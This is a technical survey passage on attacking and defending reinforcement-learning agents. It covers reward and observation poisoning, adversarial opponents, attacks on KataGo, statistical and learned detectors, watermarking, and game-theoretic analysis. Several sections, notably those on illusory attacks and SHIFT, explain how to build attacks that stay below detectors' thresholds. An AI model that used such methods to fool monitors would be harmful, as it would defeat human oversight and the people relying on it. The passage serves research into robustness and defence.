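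An attacker that aims only to ruin the agent's policy may not need to adapt, because this is easier than making the agent learn a chosen action in a state it seldom visits. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers that know neither the agent's learning algorithm nor the dynamics of the task. These attackers made several standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn poor policies by corrupting the rewards on a small fraction of training steps.

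If the attacker can change each reward only slightly, even full knowledge of the agent doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues prove that changes of at most Δ can shift a Q-learner's value estimates by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. In room 0 of the two-room task, moving is worth 8.7 and staying 7.89, a gap of 0.81, and the gap in room 1 is larger. To reverse the smaller gap, an attacker would have to lower one estimate and raise the other by a total of 0.81. Since 1 − γ is 0.1 in this task, any Δ below 0.1 × 0.81 / 2, or about 0.04, leaves the agent with the best policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Scaling up all the rewards helps only if the attacker can't scale up its changes too.

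### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

Zhang and colleagues train agents against false observations by letting the attacker retrain as the agent changes. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker, which doesn't need to see inside the agent's network.

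Attackers trained in this way are stronger than earlier ones. An ordinary agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earns a reward of 7,117 when it isn't attacked. The best earlier attack reduced the reward to 489 by making the robot stop moving, while the learned attack reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

In alternating training, the researchers update the agent against a fixed attacker, then update the attacker against the fixed agent, and repeat. They also combine this with smoothing, which penalises an agent if its actions change a lot when an observation changes slightly. The table gives average rewards for HalfCheetah and for Ant, a four-legged robot. The rewards under attack are the lowest from six kinds of attack, some of which used attackers trained specifically against the finished agent.

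| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, under attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Against an earlier, weaker attack | 5,241 | 447 | 3,469 | −672 |
| Smoothing only | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating, with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

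Training against a weak attacker gives little protection from a strong one. Alternating training helps much more, but on both robots it is less effective under attack than smoothing alone. Smoothing works because the attacker can change each observation only by a limited amount, so the false observation stays close to the true one. Combining alternating training with smoothing works best under attack, but the agent still loses more than a fifth of its reward on HalfCheetah and almost a third on Ant.

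### Opponents that exploit a particular agent

In a game, an attacker doesn't need access to the agent's sensors or rewards, because its own behaviour is part of what the agent sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) train opponents for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of the time, while theirs wins 86% without ever standing up. It lies in contorted positions, and the runner usually falls over without being touched.

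The runner has already practised extensively against other opponents. The new blocker trains against a frozen copy of the runner, using less than 3% as many steps as the runner trained for. The blocker wins by confusing the runner. When the researchers stopped the runner from seeing the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of games.

They then trained the original runner further against this blocker, and the blocker's share of wins fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner forgot how to deal with ordinary blockers. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training largely prevented this, although the ordinary blocker's share of wins still rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers next trained new blockers against each of the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first blocker originally had. But they had to trip the runner instead of confusing it. Gleave and colleagues take this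 change as a sign that training against many different opponents might work better.

### Practising against several attackers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains why a single attacker may be a poor training partner. For example, suppose a robot learns to walk east while an attacker makes the wind blow from the north. The robot learns to lean into the wind. Because it has learned to cancel only that disturbance, it may topple over if the wind stops or comes from the south instead.

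In experiments with simulated robots, attackers added small disturbances to the robots' actions. Agents trained against one attacker did well against it but very badly against attackers from other training runs. Agents trained against three attackers, with one chosen at random for each attempt at the task, also coped with attackers from other runs.

The researchers also tested the agents on robots with altered friction. The average rewards show a large benefit on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but not on Ant.

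| Attackers in training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, adding more than three attackers did not raise the reward further. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this is because each attacker trains less when more of them share the same amount of training, but they did not test this. Their agents also had no memory, so they could not tell which attacker they faced and had to find one policy that worked against all the attackers. The transformers that Sasnauskas and colleagues train can adjust to each attacker as their record grows.

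### Go programs that stay vulnerable

Go should favour the defender because the best programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and a program can defend itself well without playing worse otherwise. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. In this attack, the attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring. The original cyclic attacker beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs can easily beat that attacker.

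KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to its training games, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computation used for the defence. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. The developer also added positions from newer attackers to the training games, but a retrained cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

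The second defence was to train the program and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which trained against this final program, won up to 90% of games, and still won 42% when the program searched 65,536 positions for each move.

The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds did make attacks harder when the program could search deeply.

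The third defence replaced the program's convolutional neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer. If the old design had caused the weakness, this should have removed it. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games when the new program searched 65,536 positions per move.

Most of these attackers use the same idea with rings and inner groups of different shapes. People find the variations about equally easy to counter, but the programs seem to learn a defence against the shapes they have practised on without learning the general principle.

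This means that defending against a fixed attacker takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the remaining weaknesses, but that developers would first need ways to find new attacks with less computation. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while attackers look for a way to beat it. In their experiments, each attacker trained against a frozen copy of the program and could consult its network about any position.

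## Detecting an attack, and attacks built to escape detection

Robust training protects an agent best when the attacker can change its observations only slightly. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to observations so that small changes matter less. With observations scaled to a maximum of 1, it improved performance under attack by an average of 61% when the attacker could shift each observation by up to 0.05, but by only 15% when the limit was 0.2. Large changes are easier to notice, though, so detection can help against them.

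### Testing observations against the known dynamics

A detector has to choose between two explanations of the same data: normal operation, with probabilities P, and an attack, with probabilities A. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more attacks than one based on the likelihood ratio A(y)/P(y). For a sequence of observations, the detector adds up the logarithms:

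S = Σ log₂ [A(yₜ)/P(yₜ)],

where each probability takes account of the earlier observations and the agent's actions.

Suppose a robot normally slips on 20% of its moves, and an attack would make it appear to slip on 40%. A detector can keep a running sum of log-likelihood ratios, in which each slip adds log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit and each successful move adds log₂(0.6/0.8) = −0.42 bits. Under attack, the sum rises by an average of 0.15 bits per move, so it reaches 10 bits after about 66 moves. The observed moves are then roughly 1,000 times as likely under attack as without one. Without an attack, the sum falls by an average of 0.13 bits per move.

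That fall delays detection if the attack starts late. After 1,000 normal moves the sum is about −132, and the detector would need nearly 900 moves under attack just to get back to zero. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method therefore resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence limits what any detector can achieve. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed attacks, then

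α log₂[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α)/β] ≤ D(P‖A).

With a divergence of 0.1 bits per episode and a false alarm rate of 3%, no detector can catch more than about 14% of attacks from one episode. Over ten independent episodes, the divergence adds up to 1 bit and this limit rises to 57%. If the divergence is zero, the detector raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack.

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out when the divergence is zero for attacks on actions. The agent knows the task and sees every true state, but learns its average reward only at the end. An attacker who replaces the agent's actions can escape detection indefinitely only if the probabilities of moving between states stay exactly the same. Otherwise, detection error rates fall exponentially over time, at a rate that depends on the divergence per step.

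In the two-room example, a detector can spot any swap of buttons at once, because a and b always lead to different rooms. Now add a button c that leads to either room with equal probability and earns a bonus. An attacker who replaces every press of c with a or b, chosen with equal probability, removes the bonus without changing the probability of reaching each room. An attacker who can change only actions needs such a match to escape detection. An attacker who can change observations has more freedom, because they control the evidence that the detector examines.

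### Detectors that learn what is normal

A real agent rarely knows P exactly, and has to learn it from clean data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. One of them, PEDM, trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network draws several predictions, and the detector's score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest one:

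zₜ = min over all predictions ŝ of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖².

An alarm sounds if the score exceeds the highest one seen in a separate set of clean data.

Several of the detectors recognised corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime well, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fifteen detectors in six environments. The best one gave an abnormal moment a higher score than a normal one about 96% of the time. It was designed to compare how likely each transition is forwards and in reverse, but including the reverse direction brought no measurable benefit. Both benchmarks use ready-made anomalies, which are easier to detect than an attacker who knows the detector and tries to avoid it.

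An agent that has learned only values, without a model of the dynamics, can still check them for consistency. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who watches the system, builds a model of it, and then feeds the agent false states generated by that model. For each state and action, the agent averages the deviation

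d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′),

where Q̂(s, a) is its estimate of the value of taking action a in state s, and V̂(s′) is its estimate for the next state. By the Bellman equation, the average should be near zero. If the estimates are accurate to within ε, an average beyond (1 + γ)ε indicates an attack.

Suppose the attacker wrongly believes that button b in room 1 moves the agent to room 0 one time in ten. An agent that stays in room 1 expects 9.5, but the false observations imply 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8.13 = 9.36, a deviation of 0.137. The deviation must exceed twice the threshold to guarantee detection without false alarms, so the agent's estimates must be accurate to within 0.036. An agent that knew the transition kernel would need to observe only one such move to detect the attack, because b never leads out of room 1.

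The agent and the attacker both make smaller errors as they gather data. Rani and Franceschetti prove that, with any detector, the agent's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. Their method achieves that proportion, but with a constant that grows steeply as the discount factor approaches 1. It also can't detect an attack if the attacker's model is wrong in a way that leaves the expected values unchanged, because the deviations stay at zero.

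### Switching policies after an alarm

An agent can also respond to an alarm by switching policies instead of stopping. Lee, Havens and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks*, studied an agent with two sub-policies and a master policy that chooses between them using each one's advantage, a measure of how the rewards compare with those expected under that sub-policy. The agent had to reach the centre of a 21-by-21 grid while an attacker switched a mirror attack on and off. When the attack was on, the agent's observations placed it to the left of the goal when it was actually on the right.

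The agent learned to use one sub-policy in normal conditions and the other under attack. The second had learned the inverse of the mirror, so it moved away from where the goal appeared to be. This worked well when the attack switched on or off every 10,000 steps, except when the master policy chose the wrong sub-policy. Rewards fell when the intervals were shorter than 250 steps, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the master policy could no longer tell the two conditions apart. The method also relies on true rewards, although in this task the transitions would reveal the mirror too, since an agent that moves left appears to move right.

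The more recent *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot agent that uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The agent treats large errors in the predicted states or rewards as a sign that something has changed. This check catches an attacker whose false observations contradict the predictions, but misses one who makes the observations agree with them.

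### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues make agreement with the normal dynamics part of the attacker's problem. An ε-illusory attack ν gives the agent the lowest expected return, subject to

D(P‖A_ν) ≤ ε,

where P and A_ν are the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions without and with the attack. The attacker can use a different false observation each time, and can base it on the true state and everything the agent has seen and done. To find such attacks, the researchers train the attacker with a penalty on the divergence, and raise the penalty whenever the divergence exceeds ε. If ε is zero, the attack is perfect, and no test on the observations can detect it.

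They illustrate this with a one-step task. The state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. An attacker who always shows the wrong state does the most harm to a trusting agent. But the agent sees "1" two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, a divergence of 1/3 bit per episode, so it will notice the attack after enough episodes.

The perfect attack always shows state 1 as "2", and shows state 2 as "1" half the time. The agent then sees "1" with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as often as it would without the attack. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker has to show state 2 correctly half the time.

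In longer tasks, the attacker also has to make each observation follow from the one before. Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attack does this by replacing the start state with its mirror image, which is equally likely, and then simulating the episode from there using the agent's own actions. In CartPole, a pole that leans slightly to the right appears to lean to the left. The agent pushes the cart left to catch it and sees the pole straighten up, while the real pole falls to the right.

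They tested these attacks on four control tasks. The agent used PEDM with a CUSUM rule, set to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that set off the alarm. The conventional attack is the learned attacker from Zhang and colleagues' work on alternating training. This attack and the ε-illusory attack could shift each observation by at most 0.2, while the perfect attack had no such limit.

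| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The illusory attacks did less harm than the conventional one in every task, but almost always escaped the detector. The ε-illusory attacks escaped partly because the researchers adjusted ε in each task to this detector's sensitivity. A better detector, or the same one with more data, might catch them. On HalfCheetah the attack set off fewer alarms than normal operation, which suggests that its observations were unusually predictable. A detector that also flagged scores that were too low might have caught it.

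Ten graduate students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 81% of videos of the conventional attack as suspicious, but only 32% of those of the ε-illusory attack and 34% of those with no attack. The difference between the ε-illusory and no-attack videos was not statistically significant, but with ten participants and false alarms on a third of normal videos, the study could not have detected a small difference.

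Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no independent reward signal while it is under attack. Any signal the attacker has not forged can reveal even a perfect attack. In CartPole, the episode ends after about 30 steps because the real pole has fallen, although the agent still sees it upright. This ending can reveal the attack, but only after the harm is done.

### Undetectable but not irreversible

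A defender who knows the attacker's rule can often learn something about the state from observations that look perfectly normal. In the one-step task, the perfect attack shows "1" only when the state is 2, so a defender who sees "1" knows the state is 2. After "2", the two states are equally likely. The state's entropy is 0.92 bits before the observation and averages 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 bits after it, so the observation still provides 0.25 bits of information about the state.

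An attacker can also remove this information by ignoring the true state and showing "1" at random one time in three. This zero-information attack produces the same frequencies as normal operation, so it is also undetectable.

To see what the remaining information is worth, suppose the correct action earns 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action earns nothing. A trusting agent's expected return is then 1 without an attack, 0 if the attacker always lies, and 1/6 under the perfect attack. These match the returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues report.

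| Attack | Detectable? | Information left | Trusting agent earns | Defender who knows the rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.92 bits | 1 | 1 |
| always shows the wrong state | yes | 0.92 bits | 0 | 1 |
| perfect illusory attack | no | 0.25 bits | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| independent random draw | no | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Under the perfect attack, the informed defender takes the action for state 2 when it sees "1" and the action for state 1 when it sees "2". Under the independent draw, it can only take the action for state 1 every time. The independent draw is therefore the worst of these attacks for an informed defender, although the other two do more harm to a trusting agent.

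The remaining information doesn't always help the defender. If the correct action earned 1 in both states, the informed defender would earn 2/3 under the perfect attack, the same as if it ignored the observation and always took the action for state 2.

The perfect attack on CartPole is easier to undo. A defender who knows the rule can recover the true start state by mirroring its first observation. CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so a defender with an accurate model can then calculate every later state from its own actions, without using later observations. If the dynamics were random, the defender would still know where it started, but its estimate of the current state would grow less accurate over time, because the later observations come from a simulation with its own random events.

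In all these cases, the defender has to know that the attack is under way, and it cannot learn this from any test on the observations. Suppose the attacker in the one-step task secretly tosses a coin before each episode and uses the perfect attack only on heads. After observing "1", the defender should consider the two states equally likely, and after "2" it should give state 1 a probability of 1/4. With the rewards above, the action for state 1 is best in both cases and earns 2/3 on average. The sensor therefore doesn't help the defender, even though it knows the attacker's rule and the odds of the coin.

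### Denoising, and false images that look clean

Many defences for agents with cameras try to reconstruct the true observation without knowing the attacker's rule. They rely on real images being a tiny fraction of all possible images, so that a slightly corrupted image usually has one real image near it. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines three ways of cleaning an observation. The first adds small random noise to counteract the attacker's noise. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The third keeps only the main directions in which normal observations vary.

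More powerful defences use diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing noise step by step. One of them, DMBP, uses the agent's recent history to reconstruct the current state. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirm that DMBP works well against ordinary corruption. It can also undo a rotation of the whole image if its diffusion model has been trained on rotated images. With this defence, an agent playing Pong scored 20 out of a possible 21 with the screen turned by three degrees. A rotation is close to a one-to-one relabelling, so the positions of the ball and bats can still be recovered.

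Sun and colleagues' attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic next frame from the history, while a second influence pushes the frame towards one that leads the agent to act badly. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes a detail, for instance by removing pedestrians from a crossing in front of a car. SHIFT-I continues the false history the agent has already seen, so that the car appears to have passed a crossing it has not yet reached.

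The table gives the average rewards in Pong and in Highway, a driving task. The noise attack makes small changes to each observation, chosen to mislead the agent.

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, DMBP | Highway, no defence | Highway, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| noise | −21.0 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O | −21.0 | −12.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-I | −21.0 | −20.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

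DMBP removes almost all the effect of the noise in Pong but does little against SHIFT. An image of an empty crossing has no noise to remove. If the defender sees the same picture whether or not pedestrians are present, it cannot tell from the picture alone whether they are there.

Sun and colleagues say that no existing attack fully combines three properties: changing the meaning of an image, fitting the history the agent has seen, and staying close to the truth. SHIFT-O makes objects vanish abruptly, which does not quite fit the history. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts far from reality, so a single true frame would expose it.

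The detectors tested against SHIFT missed both versions. Two of them measured how much each frame differed from the previous one, but they also missed a one-degree rotation of the image, so evading them was not a demanding test. A third looks for traces that diffusion models leave in images. It flagged at least 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's, though it had not been trained on any of SHIFT's frames. Unlike PEDM, none of the three checks whether a frame is a plausible result of the agent's last action. SHIFT-I might fail such a check, since it is designed to generate frames without using the last action.

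Other attacks on images have also been made more realistic. *CIVA* (2026), which targets agents with visual world models, adapts the illusory attack by penalising the distance between the false frame and the frame a model predicts. This encourages plausible frames but does not guarantee a small divergence over a whole episode. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to design natural-looking patches that mislead a robot when they appear in its camera's view.

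### Secret signals in the agent's own actions

A defender can also make normal behaviour harder to imitate. In a replay attack, the attacker records camera images from a normal run and replays them later, so every frame is genuine. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) add a small secret random signal, a watermark, to each command that the agent sends to a robot arm. Replayed images show the arm responding to an old signal instead of the current one. A network predicts how the images should change after each command, and a CUSUM detector adds up the discrepancies.

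In simulations of a robot arm reaching for a target near a moving human arm, the detector caught none of 30 replay attacks when no watermark was used. With the watermark, it caught 29, after a median of 1.2 seconds, and in the remaining run the alarm sounded before the attack started. But the watermark also increased the number of normal runs with false alarms from 0 to 6 out of 30. In a separate test, the researchers made the robot stop when the detector reported an attack with high confidence. This reduced the number of attacked runs in which the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm from 20 out of 30 to none.

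The watermark works because the attacker cannot see the secret signal. The attacker that Franzmeyer and colleagues describe sees the agent's actions and simulates their effects. If those actions already include the watermark, the false observations will show the correct response to it, and the detector will find no mismatch.

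## Why an attacker facing an informed defender gains from secrecy and chance

Secret random choices can help an attacker much as a watermark helps a defender, but most published attacks on observations do not use them. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) sorts optimisation-based attacks into three types. Some disturb every observation, some disturb only a few well-chosen ones, and some steer the agent towards particular actions. All three are fixed attacks, written as functions h(s) of the current state.

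Attackers typically compute false observations by using the agent's own neural network to find a small change that misleads the agent. In their 2020 paper on false observations, Zhang and colleagues point out that the network stays frozen after training, so the same state leads to the same change. One of their attacks does draw random numbers, but only to move its search away from a starting point where the gradient is zero.

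There is also a theoretical reason. If the agent's policy never changes, the attacker has nothing to gain from chance.

### The best attack on a fixed policy

An attacker that shows false observations to an agent with a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP, as in alternating training. McMahan and colleagues extend this to attacks at all four points in a time step, with what they call a meta-MDP. Each of the four points becomes a small step of its own. The state of the meta-MDP is a record of what has happened so far in the step:

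s → (s, o) → (s, o, a) → (s, o, a, r) → s′.

At each point, the attacker may replace the newest item with another from its feasible set. The environment or the agent then supplies the next item. For example, at (s, o) the attacker can replace the observation o with o†, and the agent then picks action a with probability π(a | o†). The attacker receives a reward only once every four small steps, so each small step has a discount factor of γ^{1/4}, about 0.974 when γ is 0.9.

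Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic attack always does at least as well as any random one. If rewards take finitely many values, the attacker can find such an attack in polynomial time. Giving the agent a limited memory makes little difference, because the attacker can add the contents of that memory to the state.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the attacker's problem smaller for agents that see images. A "director" learns which change to the agent's action probabilities does the most long-term harm, and an "actor" looks for a false image that produces this change. In an Atari game, the director chooses at most 18 numbers instead of a whole image. Their attacker is again a fixed function h(s).

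In the two-room task, an attacker that chooses which label to show gains nothing from chance if the agent trusts its labels. The agent earns 0.6 from room 0 if the attacker always swaps the labels, and 3.39 if the attacker tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to swap them. A random choice between two labels gives the agent a weighted average of what it would earn with each, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two. But an agent that knows about the permanent swap can reverse it.

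### A guessing game with two environments

Suppose an informed defender faces two rooms whose buttons have either the usual wiring (wiring 1) or the reverse (wiring 2). Lu and colleagues make the two equally likely. During training, the attacker shows the defender either the true wiring or the other one. The defender can assume that the wiring it sees is the true one or that the opposite is true, and must then choose a policy without being able to test the real buttons. The table gives the value of that policy from room 0.

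| | Defender believes | Defender inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker shows the true wiring | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Attacker shows the other wiring | 0.6 | 8.7 |

In game theory, each row or column is a pure strategy, and a random choice between them is a mixed strategy. If the defender knows which row the attacker uses, it works out the true wiring every time. If the attacker shows the true wiring with probability x and the defender believes it with probability y, the defender is right with probability

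xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

When x is one half, this equals one half whatever the defender does. The attacker can announce that it tosses a fair coin, as long as it hides the result. The defender can likewise guarantee itself one half by setting y to one half. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At this equilibrium, the defender earns 4.65 on average.

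In this task the defender can do slightly better by hedging, pressing a every time in room 1 but only 37% of the time in room 0. This is close to the right policy for wiring 2, where it earns 8.25 instead of 8.7, but under wiring 1 it earns 1.45 instead of 0.6. The average is 4.85. Lu and colleagues found this policy numerically, although their text swaps the two rooms.

The attacker's coin flip also can't erase what the defender knew beforehand. If wiring 1 were the true one 80% of the time, a defender could ignore its training, always bet on wiring 1 and be right 80% of the time.

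### When the attacker needs chance

Lu and colleagues illustrate their attack with two military opponents, A and B. B thinks A is equally likely to have or lack an unlimited air defence, and sends drones to find out. A tosses a coin to decide whether to use such a defence against the drones, borrowing one if it has none of its own. A keeps to the result throughout the probing, so B learns nothing about A's real defences.

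But a simpler option for A is to never use an air defence against the probing drones. B then sees the same thing whether or not A has one, so it learns nothing even if it knows A's rule. This rule is fixed, and A doesn't need to borrow anything. In the guessing game, an attacker that always shows wiring 1 holds the defender to one half in the same way.

An attacker must randomize when it can't make different true situations look the same to the defender. For example, a permutation of the state labels still gives each state a different label, so it protects the attacker only if the defender can't tell which permutation was used.

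Limits on what the attacker can show may also force it to use chance. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, is an ordinary MDP with an added set B(s) of states that the attacker may show when the true state is s. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives a small two-step example. The agent first chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2. It then sees the attacker's label for the resulting state and chooses a final action. The right action earns 2 in state 2 and nothing in states 1 and 3, and wrong actions carry penalties. The attacker can show state 1 as "1" or "2", state 2 as "2" or "3", and state 3 as "3" or "1".

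Suppose the attacker's label can depend only on the current state. If the attacker always shows state 2 as "2", the agent can choose A and tell states 2 and 3 apart. If the attacker always shows state 2 as "3", the agent can choose B and tell states 1 and 2 apart. The agent can therefore earn an average of 1 against any such fixed rule. If the attacker instead chooses the label for state 2 by tossing a coin, neither action lets the agent reliably tell the states apart, and it earns an average of only 0.25.

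An attacker that remembers the agent's first action can do even better, and no longer needs chance. In both states, it shows "3" after A and "2" after B. The agent then earns nothing on average. Kaplowitz and colleagues' algorithm found a random strategy for the attacker that gives the same result.

### How a secret rule becomes known

Even a fixed rule is uncertain to a defender that doesn't know it. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to always show the true wiring or always show the other one. The defender is then in the same position as if the attacker had tossed a coin once and kept to the result. The attacker's gain from secrecy therefore depends on whether the defender can predict or learn the rule.

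The difference appears when the attacker uses its rule repeatedly. Suppose there are 20 training runs, with a new wiring drawn each time, and the defender finds out after each run which wiring was real. If the attacker keeps one fixed rule, the defender has to guess in the first run but is right in all the others, for an average of 19.5 correct answers. If the attacker tosses a new coin before each run, the defender averages 10 correct answers.

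A defender may also know the rule because someone has published it. If the attacker computes false observations from the agent's own network, the agent can repeat the calculation for every state it might be in and keep only the states that would produce the observation it received. If a single state remains, the agent has reversed the attack. This becomes harder when there are many states, and it fails if several of them produce the same observation. A secret random draw still protects the attacker after the rule is published, much as a secret key protects a message when the cipher is public.

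### Who sees the other's choice

In the guessing game, the result depends entirely on what each side knows when it chooses.

| Who knows what | Defender is right |
|---|---|
| The defender knows whether the attacker showed the true wiring | always |
| Neither side knows the other's choice | half the time |
| The attacker knows whether the defender will believe or invert | never |

Knowing the probabilities of an opponent's choices is much less useful than knowing the actual choice. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each side in a finite game like this one can announce its best mixed strategy in advance without losing anything, as long as it keeps the outcomes of its draws hidden.

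An attacker that replaces the agent's actions sees each action before it responds, as in the last row of the table, so neither side gains from choosing at random. The attacker can pick the most harmful replacement for the action it sees. The agent can't use randomness to hide its action from the attacker. If it mixes two actions, it earns a weighted average of what it would earn with each, so it does at least as well by always taking the better one.

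This makes the best defence easy to compute when the agent can see the true state. McMahan and colleagues work backwards from the last step. If the attacker simply wants to do harm, the value at step h is

V_h(s) = max over a of min over a† of [ r(s, a†) + E V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where a† is the action that the attacker puts in place of a, and E is the average over the next state s′.

Suppose the attacker can replace actions only in room 1, and two steps remain, with no discounting. On the last step, the agent can guarantee itself 0.15 in room 0 by moving. In room 1 it gets only 0.3, because the attacker will make it leave. One step earlier, moving from room 0 is worth 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 and staying there is worth 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, so the agent moves. In room 1 the attacker again makes it leave, for a total of 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. Solving each state and step only means comparing the possible actions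 and replacements, so the calculation takes polynomial time. The method also covers attacks on rewards and true states.

### Committing to a policy under false observations

In an observation attack, the attacker chooses what the agent sees before the agent acts. If the agent picks its action at random, it does so after the attacker has chosen, so the randomness can protect it.

McMahan and colleagues propose the defence that does best against the attacker's best response. This is the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg game, where the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker responds. If the attacker has several equally good responses, the defender assumes the one that is worst for the defender. One danger of preparing for a particular attack instead is that an attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker.

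The three-state task from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates commitment. The states form a circle, and action 1 keeps the agent in place while action 2 moves it to the next state. The agent earns 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so an unattacked agent can earn 100 from any state. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent. The table gives the value of several policies under the best attack on each.

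| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action, by a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 nine times in ten, at random | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Only the first policy relies on the labels, so false labels don't harm the other four. Zhang and colleagues use the fair-coin policy to show that a random policy can beat every deterministic policy in some state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. The biased coin in the last row does better than the fair coin from every state.

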